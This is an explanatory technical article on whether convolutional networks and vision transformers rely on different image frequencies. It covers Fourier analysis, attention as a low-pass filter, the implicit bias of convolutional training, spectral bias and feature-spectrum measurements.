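# Which Image Frequencies Convolutional Networks and Vision Transformers Use

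## Image frequencies, convolution and attention explained

A digital image is a grid of brightness values, and it holds structure at many scales at once. In a landscape photograph the horizon splits the whole frame into a light part and a dark part, while the leaves of a tree go from light to dark within a few pixels. Spatial frequency is the measure of this difference: how quickly brightness varies across an image. Low frequencies are coarse structure and high frequencies are fine detail. (The horizon and the leaves are the examples in *Chromatic and spatial image statistics predict infants’ visual preferences*, a study of taste in art.)

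Most modern image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "tabby cat" to a picture, belong to one of two families or combine them. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small learned filters at every image position. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and mixes information among them through self-attention. A common view is that the two families use different frequencies. *Advancing Vision Transformer with Enhanced Spatial Priors* (2026) states as fact that convolutions are good at high-frequency texture and transformers at low-frequency global information, and that many designers therefore combine the two. Yun, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral-Adaptive Modulation Networks for Visual Perception*, describe much the same difference between the two operations as a common finding. This view easily leads to a further claim about how the networks make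 decisions, that a CNN recognizes a cat by its fur and a transformer by its overall form.

Accuracy scores cannot settle whether that is true. *MaxViT*, by Tu, Talebi and colleagues, which introduced a hybrid network of the same name, lists two networks that each have 50 million parameters and need the same amount of computation: ConvNeXt-S, a CNN, and Swin-S, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes and 50,000 evaluation images, the CNN scores 83.1% and the transformer 83.0%. Each gets about 8,500 images wrong, but we can't tell from the scores whether they are the same images. Someone choosing between the networks for a real camera would need to know which features each one uses. If one relied on fine detail and the other on coarse structure, slightly poor focus would reduce the first one's accuracy much more, and a strong gradient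 of light across the scene might reduce the second's.

### From pixels to frequencies

The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave is a pattern of smooth light and dark stripes that covers the whole picture, and it has a frequency, a direction, an amplitude (how strong the stripes are) and a phase (where their peaks lie). For a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, with brightness $f(m,n)$ at row $m$ and column $n$, the transform is

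$$F(p,q)=\sum_{m=0}^{223}\sum_{n=0}^{223} f(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i\,(pm+qn)/224}$$

For each pair of frequencies $p$ (vertical) and $q$ (horizontal), the formula multiplies the image by a wave with those frequencies and adds up the products. The sum is large if the image contains stripes that match the wave and close to zero if it does not. This sum, $F(p,q)$, is a complex number whose length gives the wave's amplitude and whose angle gives its phase. An inverse transform adds the waves back together and restores every pixel, so the transform loses no information.

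Course notes from the University of Auckland count frequency as the number of complete cycles per image width, and most of the work on classifiers can be read in the same unit. Zero cycles per image is the average brightness. The upper limit comes from the pixel grid, because a wave needs at least two pixels per cycle, one for the light stripe and one for the dark. Nayar (2022), in *Image Processing II*, derives this as the Nyquist limit, half the sampling rate. A row of 224 pixels can thus carry at most 112 cycles, at which point the columns simply alternate between light and dark. (Diagonal waves go a little higher, to about 158 cycles, since they can reach the limit in both directions at once.)

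Nayar's lecture demonstrates this split on a photograph of a Rubik's cube. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and weakens or removes the high ones, which blurs the cube, and a lower cut-off blurs it more. A high-pass filter does the reverse, removing areas of constant brightness and keeping the places where brightness changes quickly, so the edges and corners stand out. Adding the two filtered images together restores the original photograph.

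The two bands can carry different content. Nayar combines the low frequencies of a portrait of Marilyn Monroe with the high frequencies of one of Albert Einstein, making what vision scientists call a hybrid image. A viewer close to the screen sees mostly Einstein, but from across the room the same viewer sees Monroe, because the eye's optics blur away the fine detail. Two observers who rely on different bands can therefore identify different people in the same image, and the common view is that CNNs and transformers differ in this way.

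What makes an image recognizable depends mostly on the phases of its frequencies rather than their amplitudes. When Nayar keeps every amplitude in the Monroe portrait but sets every phase to zero, the result is unrecognizable. When Nayar instead keeps the phases and replaces the amplitudes with averages from other natural images, Monroe is clearly visible. Edges are places where many waves line up, and phase determines where they line up. *Advanced Image Representation*, a textbook chapter, describes scrambling the phases at random, which turns a photograph of an art gallery into something like television static, although each frequency is exactly as strong as before.

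That list is nevertheless very regular. *Spatial regularities*, part of a book on image systems, notes that nearby points in a scene tend to have similar brightness, because they often belong to the same wall or patch of sky. Slow variation therefore dominates. In photographs of natural scenes, amplitude falls roughly in proportion to one over frequency. *A higher order visual neuron tuned to the spatial amplitude spectra* explains that when the fall-off has exactly that form, each octave (a doubling of frequency, such as 1 to 2 or 2 to 4) holds equal energy (amplitude squared).

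In a 224-pixel image, the range from 1 to 112 cycles spans a little under seven octaves. If amplitude falls as one over frequency, the three octaves from 1 to 8 cycles hold about 44% of the energy, leaving aside average brightness, but only about half a percent of the waves. The top octave, from 56 to 112 cycles, holds about 15% of the energy and three quarters of the waves. If amplitude falls slightly faster, as one over frequency to the power 1.2, the energy shares become roughly 67% and 6%. A band with little energy can still be useful, because a network can multiply a faint signal by a large weight. A filter that barely changes the picture to a human eye may therefore remove something the network needs.

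### Convolution, self-attention and inductive bias

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of learned weights, the kernel, across its input. With a 3-by-3 kernel on a single channel, the layer multiplies nine neighbouring values by nine weights, adds the products, writes the sum at the centre position and moves on by one pixel. The resulting grid of sums is a feature map. A layer has many kernels, and the next layer works on their feature maps, usually after a nonlinear step such as setting negative values to zero. Stacking layers slowly widens the input region that each output value depends on, from 3 by 3 after one such layer to 5 by 5 after two and 21 by 21 after ten. Most networks also shrink their feature maps along the way, which makes this region grow faster.

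By the convolution theorem, which Nayar derives, convolving an image with a kernel multiplies each frequency of the image by a number that depends only on the kernel. A kernel of nine equal positive weights blurs the image by averaging neighbouring pixels, so it is a low-pass filter. A kernel whose weights sum to zero responds to changes but not to flat areas. Convolution itself doesn't force a CNN to prefer high frequencies, because the kernels are learned in training and can favour either low or high frequencies.

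A vision transformer starts differently. In the standard design of Kolesnikov, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, a 224-pixel image becomes a 14-by-14 array of patches, each 16 pixels wide. A learned linear map turns the 768 colour values of a patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds information about the patch's position. Self-attention then computes three further vectors from every token, a query, a key and a value, and replaces each token by a weighted average of all the values:

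$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all 196 tokens, and $d$ is the length of a query. The product $QK^T$ scores how well each query matches each key, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one for each token. Even in the first layer, a patch in one corner can use information from a patch in the opposite corner. The weights change with the image, whereas a CNN's kernels stay fixed after training. Yun and colleagues describe both operations as graphs, in which a 3-by-3 convolution links each position to its eight neighbours and self-attention links every position to every other.

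These design choices create an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that comes from a model's design rather than its data. CNNs have a bias towards locality (they treat neighbouring pixels as more related than distant ones), and they share weights, so an ear detector works anywhere in the image. Transformers combine information from across the whole image, in a way that depends on the input. But the two designs overlap. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* that a standard ViT also shares weights, since it applies the same maps to every token, and that it keeps much of the locality, because it combines the 256 pixels of each patch into one token.

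They then removed that locality by making every pixel its own token, with position vectors learned from scratch. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the accuracy of a small ViT rose from 83.7% with 2-by-2 patches to 86.4% with single pixels. On ImageNet at reduced resolution, a large ViT went from 75.6% to 76.9%. A network can evidently learn from data what a designer would otherwise build in, so inferring frequency preferences from architecture alone calls for caution. Training also affects results. The tables in *MaxViT* include an early ViT and DeiT-B, a ViT with a later training recipe (the augmentation, regularization, schedule and objective used in training). The two have the same number of parameters and use the same amount of computation, but they score 77.9% and 83.1%. When a CNN and a transformer perform differently, the difference may well come from their training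 recipes.

Each MaxViT block combines convolution, attention within local windows and attention over a sparse grid that spans the whole image. Tu and colleagues designed it to mix information locally and globally even in the early, high-resolution stages, so it is a good test of whether such a design shifts a network towards low frequencies.

### Texture is not the same as high frequency

Discussions of the common view often treat "texture" as a synonym for "high frequency" and "shape" as a synonym for "low frequency". *Frequency-Enhanced Dual-Subspace Networks for Few-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026), for instance, builds this pairing into a classifier that uses the low-frequency part of the image as a guide to global shape. The pairing has some basis, since fur, grass and woven cloth are fine-grained in most photographs, and blurring removes that texture while a large object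 stays visible.

But outlines need high frequencies too. For example, if sharp black and white bars repeat four times across an image, their Fourier transform has a wave at 4 cycles per image and weaker waves at 12, 20, 28 and so on, with 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7 of the first wave's amplitude. The wave at 4 cycles gives the rough position of the bars, and the rest make their borders sharp. *Linear Image Processing*, a chapter of a signal-processing textbook, warns against using the frequency domain because edges are the basic feature of images and each edge spreads over a wide range of frequencies.

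Measurements on photographs fit this. *Distinguishing shadows from surface boundaries using local achromatic cues* compared small image patches containing object boundaries with patches containing the softer edges of shadows. The median share of energy in the upper half of the patches' frequency range was just under 8% for object boundaries and 6% for shadows. Sharp contours therefore have more high-frequency energy, but over nine tenths of the energy in a typical patch of either kind is at lower frequencies.

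Textures can be coarse. The stripes of a zebra that fills the frame might repeat ten times across the picture, far below the 112-cycle limit. If the photographer steps closer until the zebra appears twice as large, the stripes drop to five cycles per image, even though the zebra's coat is the same. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studies this neglected combination of texture and low frequency.

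One definition of texture in vision science uses statistics that cover all frequencies. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) goes back to Béla Julesz's conjecture that low-order statistics can model textures. One such statistic is the correlation between the brightness of two points a given distance apart. Taken over all distances and directions, these correlations contain the same information as the amplitudes of the Fourier transform, at both low and high frequencies. The arrangement of edges into an object depends heavily on phase. In Fourier terms, "texture versus shape" is therefore probably closer to amplitude versus phase than to high versus low frequency, though this translation is still rough because many real textures contain small edges of their own. The long-disputed finding that CNNs prefer texture to shape thus doesn't by itself show which frequencies they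 use.

### Layers, stored information and decisions

The question "Which frequencies does this network use?" has at least three meanings, and much of the disagreement in the literature comes from answering it in one sense and reporting the result in another.

A layer can weaken or strengthen fast variation across its input feature map. Yun and colleagues call self-attention a low-pass filter, meaning that it weakens this variation. The layer's input is rarely the image itself. In the ViT described above, the tokens form a 14-by-14 grid, and 14 samples can carry at most 7 cycles per image. Finer detail, from 8 cycles up to 112, can reach the attention layers only inside the vectors that describe each patch. A layer that averages tokens might therefore remove all variation across the grid and still pass on the information that the patches contain fur.

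Many CNNs end by averaging each final feature map down to one number. This is the strongest possible low-pass filter on features, because it keeps only the map's zero frequency. But if an earlier layer has already turned the presence of fine whiskers at some location into a large value in one channel, the average preserves that information, and the decision can depend on detail that was only two pixels wide in the photograph.

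What information the network retains is a separate question. *Beyond Compression* (2026) examines how accessible different frequencies remain from layer to layer, and whether the changes are larger than expected from the reduced number of dimensions alone. A low-pass layer does not necessarily erase information, because transformers add each layer's input back to its output, so whatever the attention step smoothed away can survive.

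Frequency reliance is how much a model's decisions depend on a given frequency band of the input. Retention is necessary for reliance but not sufficient, because the final classifier can give a well-preserved signal a weight of zero. Reliance on high frequencies also does not imply reliance on texture. The high-passed Rubik's cube consists of edges and corners, so a network that used only high frequencies could still recognize the cube by its shape.

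## Mathematical analyses of convolution and attention as filters

In *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) supported the common view by proving that a self-attention matrix is always a low-pass filter. They wanted to explain why vision transformers soon stop improving as layers are added. In one earlier comparison they cite, a ViT with 32 layers did worse than one with 24. Other researchers had noticed that the tokens in deep layers grow increasingly alike, a problem called oversmoothing.

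### The low-pass theorem

The theorem concerns the matrix of attention weights, the softmax term in the attention formula. Row $i$ of this matrix, $A$, holds the weights with which token $i$ averages all the tokens. Take one channel, meaning one number from each token's vector, and list its values over all $n$ tokens as a signal $z$. Wang and colleagues split $z$ into a constant part, in which every entry equals the average of $z$, and the remainder, which they call the high-frequency component. By their definition, an operation $f$ is a low-pass filter if repeating it makes the remainder vanish relative to the constant part:

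$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\|\mathrm{HC}[f^{t}(z)]\|}{\|\mathrm{DC}[f^{t}(z)]\|}=0$$

Here DC is the constant part (engineers call it "direct current"), HC is the remainder, and $f^t$ means applying $f$ $t$ times.

Every softmax attention matrix meets this definition, whatever the queries and keys are, because its weights are all positive and each row sums to one. Since the rows sum to one, a constant signal passes through unchanged. For any other signal, the positive weights put every output value strictly between the smallest and largest input values, so each multiplication by $A$ shrinks the spread of the values. Wang and colleagues make this precise with the Perron–Frobenius theorem for matrices with positive entries, which implies that the constant signal is an eigenvector of $A$ (a signal that the matrix only rescales) with eigenvalue 1, and that all other eigenvalues are smaller than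 1 in absolute value. Repeated multiplication therefore shrinks everything that belongs to those smaller eigenvalues toward zero.

A real ViT computes a new attention matrix in every layer. But the product of several such matrices also has positive entries and rows that sum to one, so it is a low-pass filter too.

Four tokens are enough to see the effect. Suppose each token gives itself a weight of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1:

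$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.7&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.7&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.1&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

The constant signal (1, 1, 1, 1) stays as it is. The alternating signal (1, −1, 1, −1) shrinks to 0.6 of its size, since its first entry becomes 0.7 − 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1. A mixture such as (3, 1, 3, 1), which is a constant 2 plus an alternation of 1, becomes (2.6, 1.4, 2.6, 1.4). After twelve applications only 0.2% of the alternation remains, and the four values are almost equal. (The definition needs a signal with some constant part. For the alternating signal alone, the ratio would have zero in its denominator.)

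The theorem uses "high frequency" unusually broadly, to mean every frequency except zero. The slower pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) also shrinks to exactly 0.6, and the theorem doesn't imply that a wave with one cycle across the image survives better than a wave with seven. Attention that favours nearby tokens would weaken fast waves more than slow ones, but whether a network attends this way depends on its learned weights.

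The theorem also leaves open how much a single layer smooths. For this, Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound. One attention layer multiplies the size of the high-frequency component by at most

$$\|W_V\|\sqrt{\frac{n\,e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}}$$

where $W_V$ is the matrix that computes the values and $\alpha$ is the largest attention score, in absolute value, before the softmax. The square root is never below 1 and can come close to $\sqrt{n}$, which is 14 for the 196 tokens of a standard ViT. To guarantee shrinkage for any scores at all, the norm of $W_V$ would have to be below 1/14, and nothing in ordinary training enforces that.

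### Residual connections and value weights

Besides averaging tokens, a transformer layer multiplies them by learned value and output weights and adds its input back to the result (a residual connection). Wang and colleagues included both steps in their analysis. They accepted that a residual connection can keep the high-frequency component from shrinking to zero, but argued that it amplifies low and high frequencies alike, so the network inevitably dilutes the high ones as it gets deeper.

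Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, showed that this isn't inevitable. They analysed a layer that consists of an attention matrix $A$, a residual connection and a matrix $H$, which combines the value and output weights. Such a layer multiplies each component of the signal by

$$1+\lambda_H\lambda_A$$

where $\lambda_A$ is an eigenvalue of $A$ and $\lambda_H$ an eigenvalue of $H$. The constant signal has the largest $\lambda_A$, namely 1. If $\lambda_H$ is positive, the constant signal therefore grows the most and the layer smooths. If $\lambda_H$ lies between −1 and 0, the constant signal loses the most and the layer sharpens.

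If $\lambda_H$ is −0.5 for the four tokens from before, the layer subtracts half of the attention output from its input. The constant signal then has a gain of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the alternating signal a gain of 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The mixture (3, 1, 3, 1) becomes (1.7, 0.3, 1.7, 0.3), so the alternation rises from 50% to 70% of the average. Twelve such layers would increase this ratio about 57-fold. If $\lambda_H$ is +0.5, the gains are 1.5 and 1.3, and twelve layers would reduce the ratio to about 18% of its initial value. Both cases use the same attention matrix and differ only in the sign of the other weights.

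The two results are mathematically consistent. Dovonon and colleagues themselves prove that smoothing is certain without the residual connection, but they reject extending that conclusion from the attention matrix to the whole transformer. But in their sharpening case, if one eigenvalue dominates, the tokens of a very deep network still become multiples of a single vector, even if they are no longer equal.

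Choi, Wi and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!*, come to a similar conclusion by treating tokens as the nodes of a graph. In their terms plain attention is the simplest possible graph filter, $A$ alone. They add the identity matrix $I$ and a higher power of $A$:

$$w_0 I+w_1A+w_KA^K$$

If the three coefficients are positive and sum to one, this is a low-pass filter. If $w_k=(-\alpha)^k$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and $K$ is large enough, it behaves as a high-pass filter. For $\alpha=0.5$, the first two terms are $I-0.5A$, as in the example above.

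A layer can also avoid smoothing by using several attention heads (separate attention operations whose outputs the layer adds up), although Wang and colleagues argue that extra heads only slow the smoothing. Suppose the head above, with gains of 1 for the constant signal and 0.6 for variation, is combined with a second head that averages all four tokens equally and so has gains of 1 and 0. If the output weights subtract the second head from the first, the combined gains are 0 and 0.6. The layer then removes the constant signal and keeps only variation, even though both attention matrices are ordinary softmax matrices.

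Dovonon and colleagues found that the features of four ViTs trained on ImageNet became smoother with depth, while those of a small ViT trained on CIFAR-100 became less smooth. They also tested their theory by forcing the eigenvalues of $H$ to be negative or positive during training. On CIFAR-100 the networks sharpened or smoothed their features as predicted, but on ImageNet the restriction made little difference to the balance between the constant part and the rest. One possible reason is layer normalization, which rescales every token with learned weights that can reverse the effect of $H$ if they are negative. The analysis leaves out layer normalization and the feed-forward layers that follow attention, assumes the same weights in every layer, and describes the limit of infinite depth. It is enough to refute the claim that smoothing is inevitable, but it can't predict what a particular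 12-layer network does, which requires measuring the features inside it.

### Small kernels as filters

A convolution kernel can have weights of either sign from the start. Compare two kernels of width three that slide along a row of pixels. The three-point average (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) leaves constant brightness unchanged and reduces a pattern of alternating pixels to a third of its size, with light and dark swapped. The kernel (−1, 2, −1) turns constant brightness into zero and makes the alternating pattern four times as strong. For a wave of $k$ cycles along a row of 224 pixels, the gains are

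$$G_{\text{average}}(k)=\frac{1+2\cos(2\pi k/224)}{3},\qquad G_{\text{difference}}(k)=2-2\cos(2\pi k/224)$$

At 8 cycles per image, the three-point average has a gain of 0.98 and the difference kernel (−1, 2, −1) has a gain of 0.05. At 56 cycles, their gains are 0.33 and 2. The average is a low-pass filter and the difference kernel is a high-pass filter, and a convolutional layer can learn either. The difference kernel outputs three times the difference between a pixel and the average of that pixel and its two neighbors.

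Because of the Fourier uncertainty principle, a kernel that covers only a few pixels must respond to a wide range of frequencies and cannot pick out a narrow band. The three-point average still passes half of a wave's amplitude at 47 cycles per image, whereas a 21-point average is down to half between 6 and 7 cycles. Several layers together can be more selective. Five three-point averages in a row keep 92% of a wave's amplitude at 8 cycles but only 0.4% at 56.

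Supporting the common view mathematically therefore requires showing that training steers convolutional networks towards high frequencies, even though they could learn other solutions.

### What training favours in convolutional networks

A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, and training tends to arrive at some of these solutions rather than others. Researchers call this tendency an implicit bias because no one has added a rule to produce it. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, worked out this bias for networks without nonlinear steps. However many layers such a network has, it is equivalent to a single list of weights $\beta$, one per pixel. It multiplies each pixel by its weight, sums the products and chooses between two classes by the sign of the sum.

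A fully connected linear network, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer before, can represent any $\beta$. So can a linear convolutional network, provided that its kernels are as wide as the image. The two designs can therefore express exactly the same classifiers, but gradient descent, the standard training method, chooses differently between them. In the fully connected network it arrives at the $\beta$ with the smallest sum of squares that still separates the classes by a fixed margin, regardless of depth. In a convolutional network with $L$ layers it arrives at a solution of

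$$\min_\beta \|\hat\beta\|_{2/L}\quad\text{such that}\quad y_n\langle\beta,x_n\rangle\ge 1\ \text{ for every training image } x_n$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the Fourier transform of $\beta$ and $y_n$ is the correct label, +1 or −1. (With more than two layers, the proof guarantees only a stationary point of this problem, which might not be the best solution overall.)

This penalty favours classifiers that use few frequencies. Suppose two classifiers separate the training images equally well, one using a single frequency with amplitude 2 and the other using two frequencies with amplitude 1 each. Training a fully connected network favours the classifier with the smaller sum of squared amplitudes, which is the one with two frequencies (2, compared with 4). For a convolutional network with four layers, the penalty is the sum of the square roots of the amplitudes, so training favours the single frequency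 (1.41, compared with 2). This bias gets stronger with depth.

By the convolution theorem, each layer multiplies each frequency by a separate number, so the final weight at a frequency is the product of $L$ numbers, one from each layer. This product grows slowly while all its factors are small and quickly once they are large. Frequencies whose weights grow early therefore tend to keep the largest weights, so the weights tend to be sparse across frequencies. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the same kind of sparsity in networks whose layers only rescale each input separately.

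These results do not show which frequencies the network will use, because a classifier built on a single wave at 2 cycles per image is as sparse as one built on a wave at 100. Gunasekar and colleagues also did not settle what happens when kernels are narrower than the image, as they are in almost all real CNNs.

*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) applies the uncertainty principle to narrow kernels. A kernel as wide as the image can respond to low frequencies alone, but a narrow kernel must have some of its energy at high frequencies. The paper states as a theorem that shrinking the kernels of a linear convolutional network concentrates more of the energy of $\beta$ in high frequencies.

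That conclusion needs an extra premise, because the uncertainty principle implies that shrinking a kernel spreads its energy towards both lower and higher frequencies. For example, a 21-pixel kernel of alternating +1 and −1 responds mostly to waves near 112 cycles, and cutting it to three pixels moves energy towards lower frequencies. Shrinking a kernel raises its share of high frequencies only if the wide kernel would have learned mostly low ones. This is plausible for photographs, because most of their energy is at low frequencies, but it depends on the data as much as on convolution.

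The evidence is therefore largely experimental. For the journal version, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on five image datasets. They computed the frequency below which half of the energy lies, both for the learned weights $\beta$ and for adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an image calculated to make the network mislabel it. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), this frequency was higher with local kernels than with kernels as wide as the image. The results differed on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which are greyscale pictures of digits and clothes with little useful fine detail. On greyscale CIFAR-10, the high-frequency share of the weights fell as kernel width increased from 3 to 32 pixels, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks.

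A locally connected network, used as a control, has small kernels like a CNN but learns a separate kernel for every position. On the photographic datasets, its weights and perturbations had markedly different half-energy frequencies from the CNN's, and in the 2020 experiments they had less energy at high frequencies. Small kernels are therefore not enough to produce the bias, and the network must also share them across positions.

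Caro and colleagues then added a faint pattern to every image in CIFAR-10. The pattern was different for each class and restricted to a low, medium or high band of frequencies, so a network that detected it could classify the images almost perfectly. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of linear networks with three hidden layers.

| Network | No planted signal | Low band | Medium band | High band |
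|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels as wide as the image | 40.1 | 100.0 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| Local kernels, shared | 42.5 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 98.5 |
| Local kernels, not shared | 42.2 | 100.0 | 47.4 | 54.7 |

The ordinary convolutional design detected the high-frequency signal, and the other two mostly failed to detect it. The columns aren't comparable because the experimenters made the high-frequency signal a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one, to account for the weaker high frequencies in photographs. Depth mattered a great deal, since local shared kernels with one hidden layer reached only 53.6% in the high band.

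This is good evidence that convolutional training can exploit fine detail that other designs overlook. It is weaker evidence about how a CNN classifies ordinary photographs, which have no added feature that perfectly predicts the class. Adversarial perturbations are similarly limited because they show what most easily disturbs a network, which may not be what it normally relies on. For linear networks, theory predicts a perturbation proportional to $\beta$, but in the 2020 experiments the rank correlation between the spectra of the perturbations and $\beta$ was only 0.24 to 0.35. Ortega Caro and colleagues explain that an attack needs only a few of the directions to which a network is sensitive.

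Caro and colleagues also found that, among networks trained on ImageNet, perturbations against pure CNNs had the highest frequencies, perturbations against ViTs had the lowest, and perturbations against hybrids of the two fell in between. However, the networks came from a public collection, so their training recipes may have differed along with their architectures.

A more controlled test removes the convolution in a ViT's patch embedding. The embedding normally applies the same linear map to every patch, which is equivalent to sliding a patch-sized kernel across the image one patch at a time. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained small ViTs on CIFAR-10 with this shared map and with a separate map for each patch. Using separate maps moved the adversarial perturbations to lower frequencies for all three patch sizes they tried. With 4-pixel patches, the two versions were almost equally accurate,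 at 80.1% and 80.2%, so a difference in accuracy can't explain the shift. The attacks still succeeded on at least 99.7% of images against every one of these ViTs.

Yun and colleagues study kernel size by calculating how convolution and attention affect the frequencies of a signal on a graph. A low-frequency signal takes similar values at linked positions, and a high-frequency signal takes different ones. The operation determines which positions are linked, so a larger kernel links more of them. In 240 simulations on a 16-by-16 grid, small kernels passed low frequencies and some of the middle and high ones. Larger kernels acted increasingly like low-pass filters, which is also how self-attention behaved. This agrees with the direction of Caro and colleagues' result.

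But the simulations used random weights, and trained weights are not random. A 21-pixel kernel can hold the weights (−1, 2, −1) at its centre and zeros everywhere else, which makes it exactly as high-pass as the small kernel. The frequency scale also depends on the graph. When every position is linked to every other, as in self-attention, all signals that average to zero have the same graph frequency, so the analysis distinguishes only constant from non-constant signals, as does the theorem of Wang and colleagues.

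### Token frequency and image frequency

The theorems about attention apply to each channel separately, as a signal across tokens. On the 14-by-14 grid of a standard ViT, such signals reach at most 7 cycles per image, and the channels hold any finer detail. A low-pass filter across tokens can therefore weaken coarse variation in the image while preserving fine detail, the opposite of what the term suggests.

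Attention's low-pass filter acts on differences between patch tokens, so it can keep fine stripes in an image while removing coarse shading. Vertical stripes that repeat 56 times across a 224-pixel-wide image repeat every 4 pixels. Every 16-pixel patch then contains exactly four repeats, so all the patches are identical. The patch embedding gives them all the same token, leaving aside the position information that the network adds, and attention leaves this constant signal unchanged. If the image instead changes gradually from light to dark and back once across its width, the tokens differ from patch to patch, and repeated averaging removes those differences.

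Waves whose frequencies differ by a multiple of 14 cycles per image produce signals that vary at the same rate across tokens. Stripes at 57 cycles per image, for example, produce token signals that vary at one cycle per image, as the gentle shading does. The network can tell the two apart only by which channels carry the signal. A proof that attention suppresses high token frequencies is therefore no reason to expect that a ViT ignores fur or whiskers.

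The gap between token frequency and image frequency narrows as the token grid gets finer. Attention on a 56-by-56 feature map can represent up to 28 cycles per image, and in the transformers with single-pixel tokens that Nguyen and colleagues built, the two frequencies are the same.

A related problem in deep CNNs is that knowing the gain of every kernel is not enough to work out which image frequencies affect the decision. The convolution theorem describes a kernel's effect on its own input, and only the first layer's input is the image. The usual nonlinear step, which sets negative values to zero, then mixes frequencies. For example, it turns (1, −1, 1, −1), a signal at the highest possible frequency, into (1, 0, 1, 0). This adds a constant part, the average of 0.5, which a later low-pass kernel can pass on. The linear networks of Gunasekar and colleagues have no such step, which is why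 exact results about them are possible and also why those results may not carry over to working classifiers.

### Spectral bias

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, showed that neural networks learn low frequencies first, a preference known as spectral bias. They trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies of 5, 10 and so on up to 50. The network learned the slow waves before the fast ones, even when the fast ones had up to ten times the amplitude. These are frequencies of the function the network learns, not of an image. If spectral bias referred to image frequencies, it would suggest that CNNs start with coarse structure, which would seem to contradict the common view.

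In spectral bias, "frequency" refers to how quickly a learned function's output changes as its input changes, rather than to spatial frequency within an image. For a classifier, the input is a whole image, so this frequency describes how the output varies from one image to another. Two simple functions show the difference. The first multiplies an image by a checkerboard of +1 and −1 and adds up the result. It depends only on the finest detail an image can hold, but it is linear in the pixels, so its output changes steadily as the pixel values change. The second multiplies an image's average brightness by 1,000 and returns the sine. It depends only on zero spatial frequency, yet its output oscillates with tiny changes in brightness. Spectral bias predicts that a network would learn the checkerboard function more easily.

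Rahaman and colleagues also tested real images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They added a wave to the labels, $\sin(k\|x\|)$, where $\|x\|$ is the overall magnitude of the image's 784 pixel values. Low-frequency waves disturbed learning from the start, while the network fitted high-frequency waves only late in training. These frequencies describe how the label varies across the space of possible images, not patterns within a single image.

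The theory of spectral bias also doesn't distinguish CNNs from other networks. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, very wide networks learn simpler, more slowly varying functions more easily. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks in the Kernel Regime* (2022) extends a related result to deep networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers. Because all of these networks share the tendency, it can't explain why a CNN would rely on finer detail than a network of another design.

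Function frequency and image frequency can still interact through the data. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured both in CIFAR-10 classifiers. They made the label noise depend on the strength of one chosen wave in the image, which let them set the wave's spatial frequency separately from how quickly the noise changed with the wave's strength. The networks learned the noise most readily when it depended on low spatial frequencies, which dominate natural photographs.

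## Frequency measurements inside trained networks

The description of attention layers as low-pass filters and convolutions as high-pass filters comes from Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*. They measured the features of trained networks rather than deriving the layers' behavior from theory. Their two main ImageNet models, a small ViT and the 50-layer CNN ResNet-50, had the same training recipe, so differences in augmentation or training length can't explain their results.

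### Park and Kim's feature spectra

Park and Kim took the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the feature maps after each layer and averaged the amplitudes over channels. They then compared the centre of the spectrum, which is the average of the map, with its edge, where values alternate from one grid position to the next:

$$\Delta=\log A(\pi)-\log A(0)$$

Here $A(0)$ is the amplitude at the centre, $A(\pi)$ is the amplitude at the edge, and $\pi$ is the highest frequency the grid can hold. With natural logarithms, a centre amplitude of 100 and an edge amplitude of 1 give a $\Delta$ of −4.6. A layer that doubles the edge amplitude raises $\Delta$ to −3.9. A layer that halves the centre amplitude instead has the same effect, so a rise in $\Delta$ doesn't prove that a layer amplified anything.

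In the ViT, almost every attention layer lowered $\Delta$, while the feed-forward (MLP) layers, which follow attention and process each token separately, raised it. ResNet-50 also raised it. In the early part of the ViT, however, attention increased the high-frequency amplitude, as convolution does. Park and Kim took this as a possible argument for hybrids that start with convolution and end with attention. They found the same general pattern in two other transformers, Swin and PiT (a ViT that shrinks its token grid in stages).

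The low-pass theorem of Wang and colleagues covers only the matrix of attention weights, so the early exception doesn't contradict it. Park and Kim note that the proof doesn't guarantee that a whole attention block acts as a low-pass filter.

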